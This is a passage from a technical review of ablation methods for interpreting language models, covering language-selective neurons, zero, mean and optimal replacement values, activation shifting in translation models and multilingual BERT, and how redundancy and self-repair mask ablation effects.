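| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
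| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The model scores lowest in each language when that language's own neurons are ablated, but ablating the Spanish neurons lowers its French score almost as much as ablating the French ones. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered one Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English phrases, so some of the drop in scores may come from answering in the wrong script or language.

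### What the selected neurons respond to

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, point out that a neuron can be active mainly in one language without being necessary to the model. They therefore selected neurons by their estimated relevance to the model's predictions rather than by activity. In LLaMA2-7B, zeroing their Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy on Vietnamese reading questions from 37.2 to 22.3 percent, while zeroing the neurons chosen by LAPE left it at 38.3. Zeroing Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons also lowered accuracy on an English test from 45.8 to 35.2 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests, so the model lost all its above-chance accuracy in Vietnamese and about half in English. The effect was therefore far from specific to Vietnamese. The LAPE result also does not contradict Tang and colleagues, since multiple-choice accuracy can stay steady when perplexity worsens.

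The neurons that LAPE selects seem to depend on writing system more than grammar. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied LAPE to texts in their usual script and to the same texts in Latin letters. The two sets of selected neurons typically had a Jaccard index below 0.3, and the set for the Latin version barely overlapped with the English set. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the selection much less, with an overlap often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai. An ablation effect specific to Chinese could therefore be an effect on Chinese characters, because Chinese and English text differ in script as well as vocabulary and grammar.

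Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, extended the crossed design to English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. For each kind of text, they zeroed the 2 percent of neurons whose activation was most concentrated on it. They excluded the most active 0.1 percent of all neurons, which are necessary for every kind of text, and subtracted the increase in loss from zeroing the same number of random neurons. In three models, the loss rose by an average of 1.82, 2.19 and 3.37 nats on the kind of text for which the neurons were selected, and changed by at most 0.06 nats on the others.

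Even such a clean table shows the effects of ablation only on the texts tested. Zeroing the code neurons barely affected the loss on English Wikipedia text, but it lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, also in English, by 16 to 24 points more than zeroing random neurons did. A researcher who looked only at the table would have concluded that these neurons matter only for code.

Armstrong and colleagues found no comparable neurons for academic subjects, although a linear probe identified the subject of a question with more than 85 percent accuracy. None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60 percent of its activation in one of four subject groups. Removing the neurons for one group harmed that group at most 2.4 times as much as the others. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to training data, since English and Chinese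 texts share few tokens, while biology and physics questions share most of theirs.

### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ran the two-by-two test for Chinese and English on 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, 32 to select neurons and 12 to measure the damage. They ranked MLP neurons by gradient times activation, zeroed the top neurons for each language, and compared the damage with that from equally many random neurons. These are the results for seven of the models, in nats:

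| Model | S_zh | S_en | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8 | −0.7 | 9.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 6.8 | 1.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.8 | −4.2 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

In all 17 models, removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt performance on Chinese significantly more than on English, and the interaction was significantly positive. But S_en was significantly positive in only five, so most models show a one-sided effect. With only 12 test sentences per language, the estimates are imprecise, and even the −4.2 for Llama-3.1-70B is not significantly different from zero.

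In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, the ablation raised the loss by 10.7 nats on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would give a loss of 11.8 nats. The ablated model therefore predicted the Chinese sentence about as badly as random guessing, so we can't tell from this example whether it had lost characters, words or grammar.

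The asymmetry between the languages depends on how neurons are ranked. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on nine models, ranking neurons by how much their activation differed between the languages. English selectivity was now significant in seven models. Chinese selectivity was also significant in all but two, both Qwen models. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal, but by these counts Chinese mostly just loses its advantage, since English can be significant without Chinese in at most two models.

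The two rankings differ because a neuron's activation does not show how much the output depends on it. Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 5 on Chinese and 1 on English, and the Chinese loss changes by 0.01 for each unit of its activation. Neuron B averages 1.2 on Chinese and 1.0 on English, and the Chinese loss changes by 0.5 per unit. Ranking by the difference in activation puts A first, at 4 against 0.2, while ranking by gradient times activation puts B first, at 0.6 against 0.05. Zeroing A has little effect on Chinese predictions, while zeroing B has more but may also harm English predictions if they depend on B.

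Tang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers of models trained mostly on English convert other languages into a representation close to English. If so, the neurons that matter most for English would also matter for Chinese, and removing them would harm both, which could explain the weak English effect.

### Random neurons moved equally far

The usual random control matches the number of neurons or parameters removed, but not the severity of the damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares how well three kinds of model predict brain recordings: intact models, models with randomly chosen parameters set to zero, and models with selected parameters set to zero. In one model, zeroing the selected parameters raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and Cui and colleagues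 acknowledge that the control does not fully rule out general damage.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter control. Its experimenters compared each neuron's whole range of activations across seven languages, including the negative values that LAPE counts as inactive. If p and q are the distributions of a neuron's activation v in two languages, their overlap is

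∫ min(p(v), q(v)) dv,

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. A neuron counts as English-selective if its English distribution overlaps little with each of the other six. The experimenters then set the selected neurons to their average activation in the other languages instead of zero.

This replacement moves the neurons 1.6 to 2.2 standard deviations from their average in their own language (a large distance, since the method selects neurons that differ strongly between languages). Moving any neurons that far might do similar damage. The experimenters therefore drew random neurons from outside the selected sets, equally many in each layer, and moved them by the same number of standard deviations. The average rises in loss for Llama-3.1-8B were:

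| Neurons moved | Target language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random, same distance | 0.013 | 0.013 |

A rise of 1.198 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by 3.3, while a rise of 0.013 lowers it by about 1 percent. The control shows that the damage does not come merely from the number of neurons, their layers or the distance moved. However, it does not match the neurons' influence on the rest of the model, since a neuron with large outgoing weights changes the block's output more than one with small weights when both move equally far. The choice of replacement value also partly explains the low damage to other languages, because it is close to the selected neurons' normal value in those languages.

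The average rise in loss was 1.198, but the rise for Chinese was only 0.009. Only 27 neurons separated Chinese from all six other languages. Another 232 separated both Chinese and Japanese from the rest, and moving them raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Comparing Chinese with English alone, as Wu and colleagues did, would classify such neurons as Chinese-selective.

Moving the 188 English neurons raised the loss by 1.466 nats, but zeroing them raised it by only 0.011, because their average activation in English is already close to zero. Gradient times activation also gives a low score to neurons with activations near zero, so Wu and colleagues' test may have missed such English neurons. Even if it had found them, zeroing them would have shown little effect.

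### Where in the MLP block to read the activation

In Llama and many other recent models, the value of a neuron inside an MLP block is a product of two numbers,

z = a · u,

where a is the gate activation and u a second value computed from the same input. Only z affects the rest of the model, but Tang and colleagues' method reads a. In Llama-3.1-8B, a is positive for about 25 percent of tokens on average, with clear differences between languages. The product z is positive for about half the tokens in every language, so LAPE is close to its maximum for most neurons and can hardly distinguish them.

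The same 2026 study measured the effect on selection by dividing the damage to the target language by the damage to the others. The experimenters changed where they read the activations but always moved the neurons at the gate:

| Activation read for selection | LAPE | Overlap of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Gate a | 22.8 | 273.7 |
| Product z | 4.5 | 193.9 |

The overlap method loses less because it uses the size of the activation as well as its sign. When the experimenters also moved the neurons at the product, its ratio fell further, to 97.2, partly because the averages for different languages are closer together there. With zeroing, it makes no difference where they intervene, since setting a to zero also sets z to zero. Armstrong and colleagues also select neurons from the product, but they average its absolute value, which can differ between languages even when the sign is evenly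 balanced.

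## Replacing activations instead of zeroing them

When a neuron is set to zero, the later layers still receive that value and respond to it. Their input hardly changes if the neuron is normally near zero, like the English-selective neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, but zeroing a neuron that is normally near 4 may give them an input that never occurred in training. Researchers have therefore tried other replacement values, such as the neuron's average or its value on a different sentence. Choosing the value also lets them test whether setting the neuron to it turns a past-tense verb into a present-tense one, instead of only whether the output gets worse.

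### Why zero is an arbitrary value

Suppose a neuron in a layer's output is 5 for singular nouns and 3 for plural ones. The later layers compute the probability that a noun is singular as σ(3 · (h − 4)), where h is the activation and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). With normal activations, the correct number has a probability of 95 percent. With the neuron at zero, the model treats every noun as plural, with a probability above 99.999 percent. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the average losses in nats are:

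| Value of the neuron | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (5 or 3) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Zero | 12.00 | 0.00 | 6.00 |
| Average (4) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Value from a random noun (5 or 3) | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

The three replacements remove the same information, since none of them depends on the noun in the sentence. An even guess between singular and plural gives a loss of 0.69. Any loss above that comes from misleading information the replacement adds. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the removal of information deletion and the addition of misleading information spoofing.

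*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing removes both parts, while substituting the average removes only the deviation. The average can matter even when the deviation doesn't. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all the blocks of a transformer read from and add to the same vector, so zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can disturb later components that are relevant. In that study, zeroing was so disruptive that the reduced models had to keep more components to perform well.

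Zero is a better choice for a model trained with dropout, because it has learned to work with missing values. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also favors spreading the same computation over many components, which makes the computation harder to locate.

### Averages, other inputs and the best constant

Let h(x) be a neuron's normal activation on the input x, and M(x, a) the model's output when a researcher sets that neuron to a. The main methods are:

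| Method | Output of the ablated model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x, 0) | What happens if the neuron contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | M(x, average of h) | What is lost if the neuron no longer varies? |
| Resample ablation | M(x, h(x′)), with x′ a random input | What happens if the neuron reflects an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual ablation | M(x, h(x′)), with x′ a matched input | Does the neuron carry what differs between the two inputs? |
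| Optimal ablation | M(x, a*) | How well can the rest of the model do without information from the neuron? |

In counterfactual ablation, x might be "The keys on the cabinet" and x′ "The key on the cabinet". In optimal ablation, a* is the constant that keeps the predictions closest to those of the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of D( M(x) ‖ M(x, a) )

where M(x) is the intact model's output and D the KL divergence. Li and Janson search for a* by gradient descent, starting from the average activation.

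No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than a*, the constant used in optimal ablation. Resample ablation, for example, uses a different value each time, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for many constants, and this average cannot be lower than the loss at a*. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

The average activation is the best constant replacement if the later layers respond linearly and the loss is a squared distance. Otherwise it can be worse than zero. Suppose a neuron is 0 on 90 percent of words and 10 on the rest, and the later layers react to any value above 0.5. Its average is 1, so mean ablation triggers the reaction on every word, while zeroing leaves 90 percent of words unchanged.

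Mean and optimal ablation also depend on the sentences used to choose the constant. If every test sentence has a plural subject, replacing the activation of a neuron that encodes grammatical number with a constant that signals "plural" doesn't hurt performance, so the neuron looks useless. The test sentences should therefore include every value of the property.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. Each of their prompts names two people and breaks off just as one of them hands something over, so the model should continue with the other person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1 percent of the loss caused by zeroing, 33.0 percent of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7 percent of that caused by resampling. Roughly nine-tenths of the typical damage from zeroing therefore came from using zero as the replacement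 value, not from the missing information. These figures are for whole heads and blocks on one narrow task, and the share could be quite different for single neurons.

The ablation method also affects which components look important. Importance rankings from counterfactual ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from optimal ablation, 0.83 with those from mean ablation and 0.59 with those from zero ablation.

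Hanna and colleagues write that mean ablation can still produce unfamiliar activations and that taking the activation from another input avoids this. Li and Janson disagree because the other neurons in a layer almost determine each neuron's value. Changing one value therefore nearly always creates a combination the model has never encountered, even if each value is normal on its own. They regard this as harmful only if later layers react to the mismatch.

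Counterfactual ablation also adds information on purpose. In the earlier example, giving a singular noun the plural value of 3 raises the loss to 3.05, compared with 0.69 for the average, because the model confidently gives the wrong answer. A larger drop in performance under this method therefore does not mean that more information was removed.

### How much the choice changes the results

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses counterfactual ablation. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Each problem had a paired version with a different answer. They scored every MLP neuron by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two versions by the gradient. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task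 with those neurons' activations on the paired inputs of another task.

Replacing the activations of the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percent, and on tasks in the other three areas by less than 0.5 percent. Many grammar ablations do not include this kind of test on unrelated abilities. The paper reports similar results with zero and mean ablation, so the separation between areas does not depend on the replacement value.

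The comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* is less reassuring. For each grammatical phenomenon in BLiMP, its experimenters replaced the 1 percent of layer-output neurons that responded most to it, in seven models. The average drops in accuracy were:

| Replacement | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61% | 1.68% | 5.93 |
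| Mean | 7.88% | 5.82% | 2.06 |

When neurons were set to their mean activation instead of zero, the damage from the selected neurons hardly changed, but the damage from random ones more than tripled. The evidence that the selected neurons are special is therefore much weaker with the mean. In five of the models, the effects of the two methods across phenomena had a correlation of at least 0.988, which the paper attributes to mean activations being almost zero in these models. In GPT-2 XL, where mean activations are often not close to zero, the correlation was 0.541.

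It is unclear how closely this test matches ordinary mean ablation. The paper describes the replacement value as an average over all units in all layers, although the stated purpose is to give each unit its typical value. If every unit received the same average, a unit whose activation is normally near 4 would still move far from its usual value.

Other comparisons don't consistently favor one method. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages, a difference within the variation between samples. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a study of models that score answers, used zeros because replacing neurons with their averages gave more variable results. *Thinking Sparks!*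 also uses zeros, because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of attention heads, but it treats a large effect only as evidence that a component is necessary under complete removal. Zeroing can add the same error every time, so stable or clear results don't show that zero is the right value.

### Controlling translations

Replacing an activation can also test a more specific prediction. If a neuron encodes tense and the decoder uses that information, changing the neuron's activation from its past-tense value to its present-tense value should change the tense of the translation and little else.

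Bau and colleagues tested this on their LSTM translation models. They labelled the tense, number or gender of words in the source sentences and their translations, and used an alignment program to find out which target word corresponds to each source word. For every encoder neuron, they then measured how well its activation on the source word predicts the property of the target word. After encoding a sentence, they set the best neurons to

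α = μ₁ + β · (μ₁ − μ₂)

on the words they wanted to change. Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the current value of the property, μ₂ its average for the desired value, and β a setting they varied. With the formula in this form, β has to be negative to move the neuron in the right direction. If the averages are −0.4 for the past and 0.3 for the present, β = −1 sets the neuron to 0.3 and β = −2 sets it to 1.0, well past the present-tense average.

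A change counted as successful if the aligned word in the new translation had the desired value. The best results for English-Spanish were:

| Property | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Tense, present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Of 3,235 present-tense verbs, 1,586 became past and only 256 stayed present. Another 1,363 no longer corresponded to any word with a tense, and these made up most of the failures to change tense. Bau and colleagues count these cases as partial successes, but they could also be a sign of damage to the translation.

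Changing more than five neurons did not help with number or gender, and Bau and colleagues suspect that these properties are more distributed than tense. Gender may also be harder to change because most Spanish nouns have only one gender, so the decoder has to find a different noun, whereas a verb has both past and present forms. In successful examples, the feminine "partes" (parties) became the masculine "partidos", and "cuestiones" (questions) became "temas". Where no suitable synonym exists, the change will fail even if a single neuron encodes gender.

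The examples also show that setting a neuron to zero can produce a specific tense rather than a verb without tense. The unmodified Spanish translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" has the past form "apoyó". Setting the tense neuron to −3 changes the verb to the imperfect "apoyaba", and setting it to 0 changes it to the present "apoya".

Some changes needed values that the neuron never has in normal use. The hidden state of a standard LSTM lies between −1 and 1, but the French example used −20 and the Chinese one −50. Chinese does not usually mark tense, and the modified translation contains an expression for an action in progress. A neuron for grammatical number had an effect within its normal range. Setting it to 0.125 on "parties" changed "Las partes interesadas" to the singular "La parte interesada", and the article and adjective changed to match. At 1, the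 translation became "Gran útil" (roughly "great useful"), which is singular but nonsense.

### Zeroing and shifting in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov compared zeroing neurons with gradually shifting their activations toward another class. The second pitfall they identify in neuron analysis is assuming that a model uses the information a probe finds in it. To test whether it does, they changed neurons in layer 2, 7 or 12 of multilingual BERT and let the remaining layers predict each word. In each English, Spanish or French sentence, they changed the vectors of all words that had the property being tested.

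They measured the error rate, which is the share of predictions that differ from the original word, and "correct lemma, wrong value", which is the share that keep the word's lemma, or dictionary form, but have a different value of the property. If a change to tense turns "makes" into "made", the prediction counts on both measures. If it turns "makes" into "prepared", the prediction counts only as an error, because the lemma is different.

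In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it often predicted meaningless punctuation. The wrong word almost never differed from the correct one only in the linguistic property being tested. The choice of neuron ranking made no clear difference, and zeroing from the bottom of a ranking was sometimes more effective than zeroing from the top.

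These results do not mean that half of the neurons are useless. The experimenters did not hide the words from the model, so it only had to reproduce a word it had already received, which requires much less information than predicting a missing word. The error rate also doesn't change when a word becomes less probable but remains the top prediction.

For the shift, Antverg and Belinkov used the same class averages as in Probeless, q(z) for the current value, such as feminine, and q(z′) for the desired one, such as masculine. They changed each selected neuron j by

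h_j ← h_j + α_j · (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

and left the other neurons alone. The coefficient α_j falls from β for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last, on a logarithmic scale. With a coefficient of 1, a word at the feminine average would move to the masculine average. Antverg and Belinkov tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate data and chose 8, because smaller values changed the property too rarely and larger ones caused more unrelated errors. Suppose the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 for feminine and 0.5 for masculine words. A feminine word with an activation of 0.3 then moves to 0.3 + 8 · 0.3 = 2.7, far beyond the masculine average.

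Shifting activations had a much larger effect than zeroing them. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 produced an error rate of 49 percent. In 37 percent of all predictions, the lemma was correct and the gender was wrong, so about three-quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same number of neurons produced an error rate of 1 percent, and 0 percent of predictions had the correct lemma and the wrong gender.

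As Antverg and Belinkov shifted more neurons, the share of such predictions rose and then leveled off. The table gives the share at that point for layer 2, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property | Weight-based ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
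| Spanish tense | 20% (110) | 15% (140) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| French number | 19% (110) | 9% (150) | 25% (60) |
| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| French gender | 17% (80) | 17% (80) | 22% (60) |

Across all three layers, Probeless has the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations of property and layer, usually with fewer neurons than the weight-based ranking. It also causes more unrelated errors, so some of its neurons affect other properties.

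### Why the best ranking for probes does worse here

Antverg and Belinkov take the poor results of the Gaussian ranking, which had been the best for small probes, as evidence that encoding and use differ. The poor results may instead come partly from the greedy search, which skips neurons that duplicate ones it has already chosen. Probeless ranks such neurons together. If neurons 7 and 300 both carry gender and the later layers use both, a shift based on the Gaussian ranking moves neuron 7 toward masculine but leaves neuron 300 at feminine, while a shift based on Probeless moves both. The Gaussian ranking can also select a neuron that differs between the genders only in its variance. Even if the model uses that neuron, the shift does not move it, because q_j(z′) − q_j(z) is zero.

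The test also favors Probeless. For a property with two values, a neuron's Probeless score is the distance used in the shift formula. Probeless therefore selects the neurons that will move furthest and gives the largest coefficients to those with the largest differences. No other ranking can move the same number of neurons by a greater total distance. The neurons at the bottom of the Probeless ranking have the smallest differences, so shifting them hardly changes the word's vector, and it is unsurprising that this had no effect on the output. A fairer test would move the neurons of every ranking by the same total distance, as the experiment on language-selective neurons did for its random controls.

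But distance cannot be the only reason for the differences. In XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, shifting neurons for English tense in layer 7 succeeded in 34 percent of cases with the weight-based ranking and in only 9 percent with Probeless. Across all properties, the two rankings were about equally good in that model, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse. The advantage of Probeless over the weight-based ranking is therefore uncertain, while the evidence against the Gaussian ranking is more consistent.

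### Steering a property and normally using it

A successful shift shows that changing certain neurons can change a property of the output, but not that the model relies on those neurons when their activations are normal, particularly if the shift is eight times the distance between the class averages. Replacing the activations with values from real words of the other class would test normal use better, because each neuron would stay within its usual range.

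A shift also cannot show that other neurons don't encode the property. In CamemBERT, a French model, shifting ten neurons in layer 2 changed the number and nothing else in 51 percent of predictions. Ten of 768 neurons can thus override the others, but the others may still encode number. A failed shift is equally hard to interpret, since the selected neurons may be the wrong ones or the unchanged neurons may outweigh them.

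In Spanish, multilingual BERT still predicts the right gender almost every time after the top 50 neurons are zeroed, but strongly shifting 50 neurons often makes it predict the wrong one. We would expect this if gender is encoded redundantly. Zeroing leaves the correct gender in the other neurons, while shifting adds a false signal that can outweigh them.

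## How the rest of the model compensates for missing neurons

If zeroing a group of neurons barely changes a model's output, the neurons may be unimportant, or other parts of the model may compensate for their loss. They can do this in three ways. Other neurons may already have been contributing the same thing. Later layers may respond differently to the changed input within the same forward pass. If researchers train the model further after the ablation, it may relearn the lost function.

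### Neurons that vote together

Suppose that after "an", five neurons each add 2 to the score of words that begin with a vowel, while the rest of the model adds 5 to the score of all other words. With n of the neurons left, the model gives words that begin with a vowel a probability of σ(2n − 5), where σ is the function from the example with singular and plural nouns.

| Neurons at zero | Probability of a vowel | Rise in loss (nats) |
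|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | – |
| 1 | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.7% | 3.04 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.00 |

Zeroing any one of the five neurons raises the loss by about 0.04, for a total of 0.21 across the five tests. Zeroing all five at once raises it by 5.00, about 24 times as much. No neuron's activation changes when another is zeroed. The first removal does little because the intact model has more neurons supporting the correct output than it needs. Gradient times activation underrates redundant neurons for the same reason, giving each one a score of only 0.013.

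Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern in the six neurons of Llama-3.1-8B that favor words with a vowel after "an". They took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests and zeroed all other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones. They then tried all 64 subsets of the group and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

| Members left in place | Mean KL divergence |
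|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
| All except 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| Only 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The effect of neuron 11888 depends heavily on which other neurons are present. Adding it to an empty group lowers the divergence by 3.88, but removing it from the full group raises the divergence by 0.01 at most. It is in layer 14, the last of the group's six layers, so removing it cannot change the activations of the other five neurons. Their existing contributions must therefore be enough to keep the divergence low without it. When an earlier neuron is removed, the later ones could also compensate by changing their activations, and the subset test cannot distinguish this from the contributions they were already making.

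Other groups have less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copy a name from earlier in the text, removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues also single out two of the nine neurons that detect the plural "-s", and one of the nine that choose between "is" and "are" after "there". The size of a group therefore does not show how many of its neurons the model can lose.

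The preference for vowels after "an" is thus localized in six neurons, which encode it redundantly. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed all six, but testing every subset is infeasible, since just 128 neurons have about 3 · 10^38 subsets. Even testing only pairs of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 105 billion ablations, or more than three years at a thousand per second.

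### Testing components after removing others

Removing one known group and then testing every other component in its absence takes less computation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this with attention heads in GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model must complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. Earlier research had identified three heads that supply the name and eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits (scores before conversion to probabilities), from an original margin of 2.57. Removing them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

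For each remaining head u, Gong and colleagues compared the size of its ablation effect with and without the main heads S:

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

This takes two evaluations per head, plus two that all heads share. A randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best score computed from the intact model alone. Gong and colleagues also proved that scores computed from the intact model alone cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because neither has any effect while the main heads are working.

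Removing other sets of three heads damaged the model about as much but did not reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage. But researchers can use the method only if they already know the first group. It would also miss a backup that acts only when a second, unknown group is missing too.

### Later layers that respond to the ablation

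In the voting example, the remaining neurons behave as before. Later layers can also change what they contribute. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues demonstrated this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted word if all other layers stay the same. The total effect is how much that logit changes after the layer is removed and later layers can respond.

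In most layers, the total effect of removing the layer was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because removal also deprives later layers of the layer's output. After the removal of attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the predicted word, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

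McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. They speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that can compensate for the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

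If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 percent of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. Researchers therefore cannot correct an ablation result by assuming that the model restores a fixed share of the head's contribution.

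### Compensation without a backup

Some of this repair does not involve any component taking over. Before a transformer predicts a word, it divides the final vector by a measure of its size, S. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything else in the vector grows. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change as

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

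If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31, so rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the missing 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. Zeroing a head can change the size of the vector especially strongly, which is another reason to prefer other replacement values.

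Repair can also occur when a later neuron stops cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct word's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in the final MLP blocks of four models. A few neurons often did much of the repair, but which neurons did so varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest for more than 16 percent of the words they examined.

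Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most compensation works like this, and that nothing switches on when a component disappears. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer (λ = −1). At each step, they measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer. They propose that this contribution is

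E(λ) = a + γ · λ,

where a and γ are constants for each component. If a is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component works against the correct answer in the intact model, with a contribution of −1.0, and supports it at the midpoint, with 0.5. An ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that had woken up, although it follows the same rule throughout. A real backup would keep its normal contribution for a while and then jump.

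Of the 81 components that the chosen neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half steps fairly well. This is evidence that the components respond gradually rather than switching suddenly, but with so few steps a gentle curve would fit too. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words for truth and falsity, so negative slopes may be less common among other components.

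The disagreement extends to GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads for names as dormant, while Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit follow a line with a negative slope. Complete removal gives only one point on the line, so it cannot show which account is correct.

Later layers also partly cancel earlier ones when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026, *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*) compared what successive layers add to a word's vector on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's contribution partly opposed the previous one, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. Removing a layer from such a model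 therefore also removes part of the correction. But GPT-2 has backup heads without showing this pattern, so the correction cannot explain every case of self-repair.

### What compensation means for location

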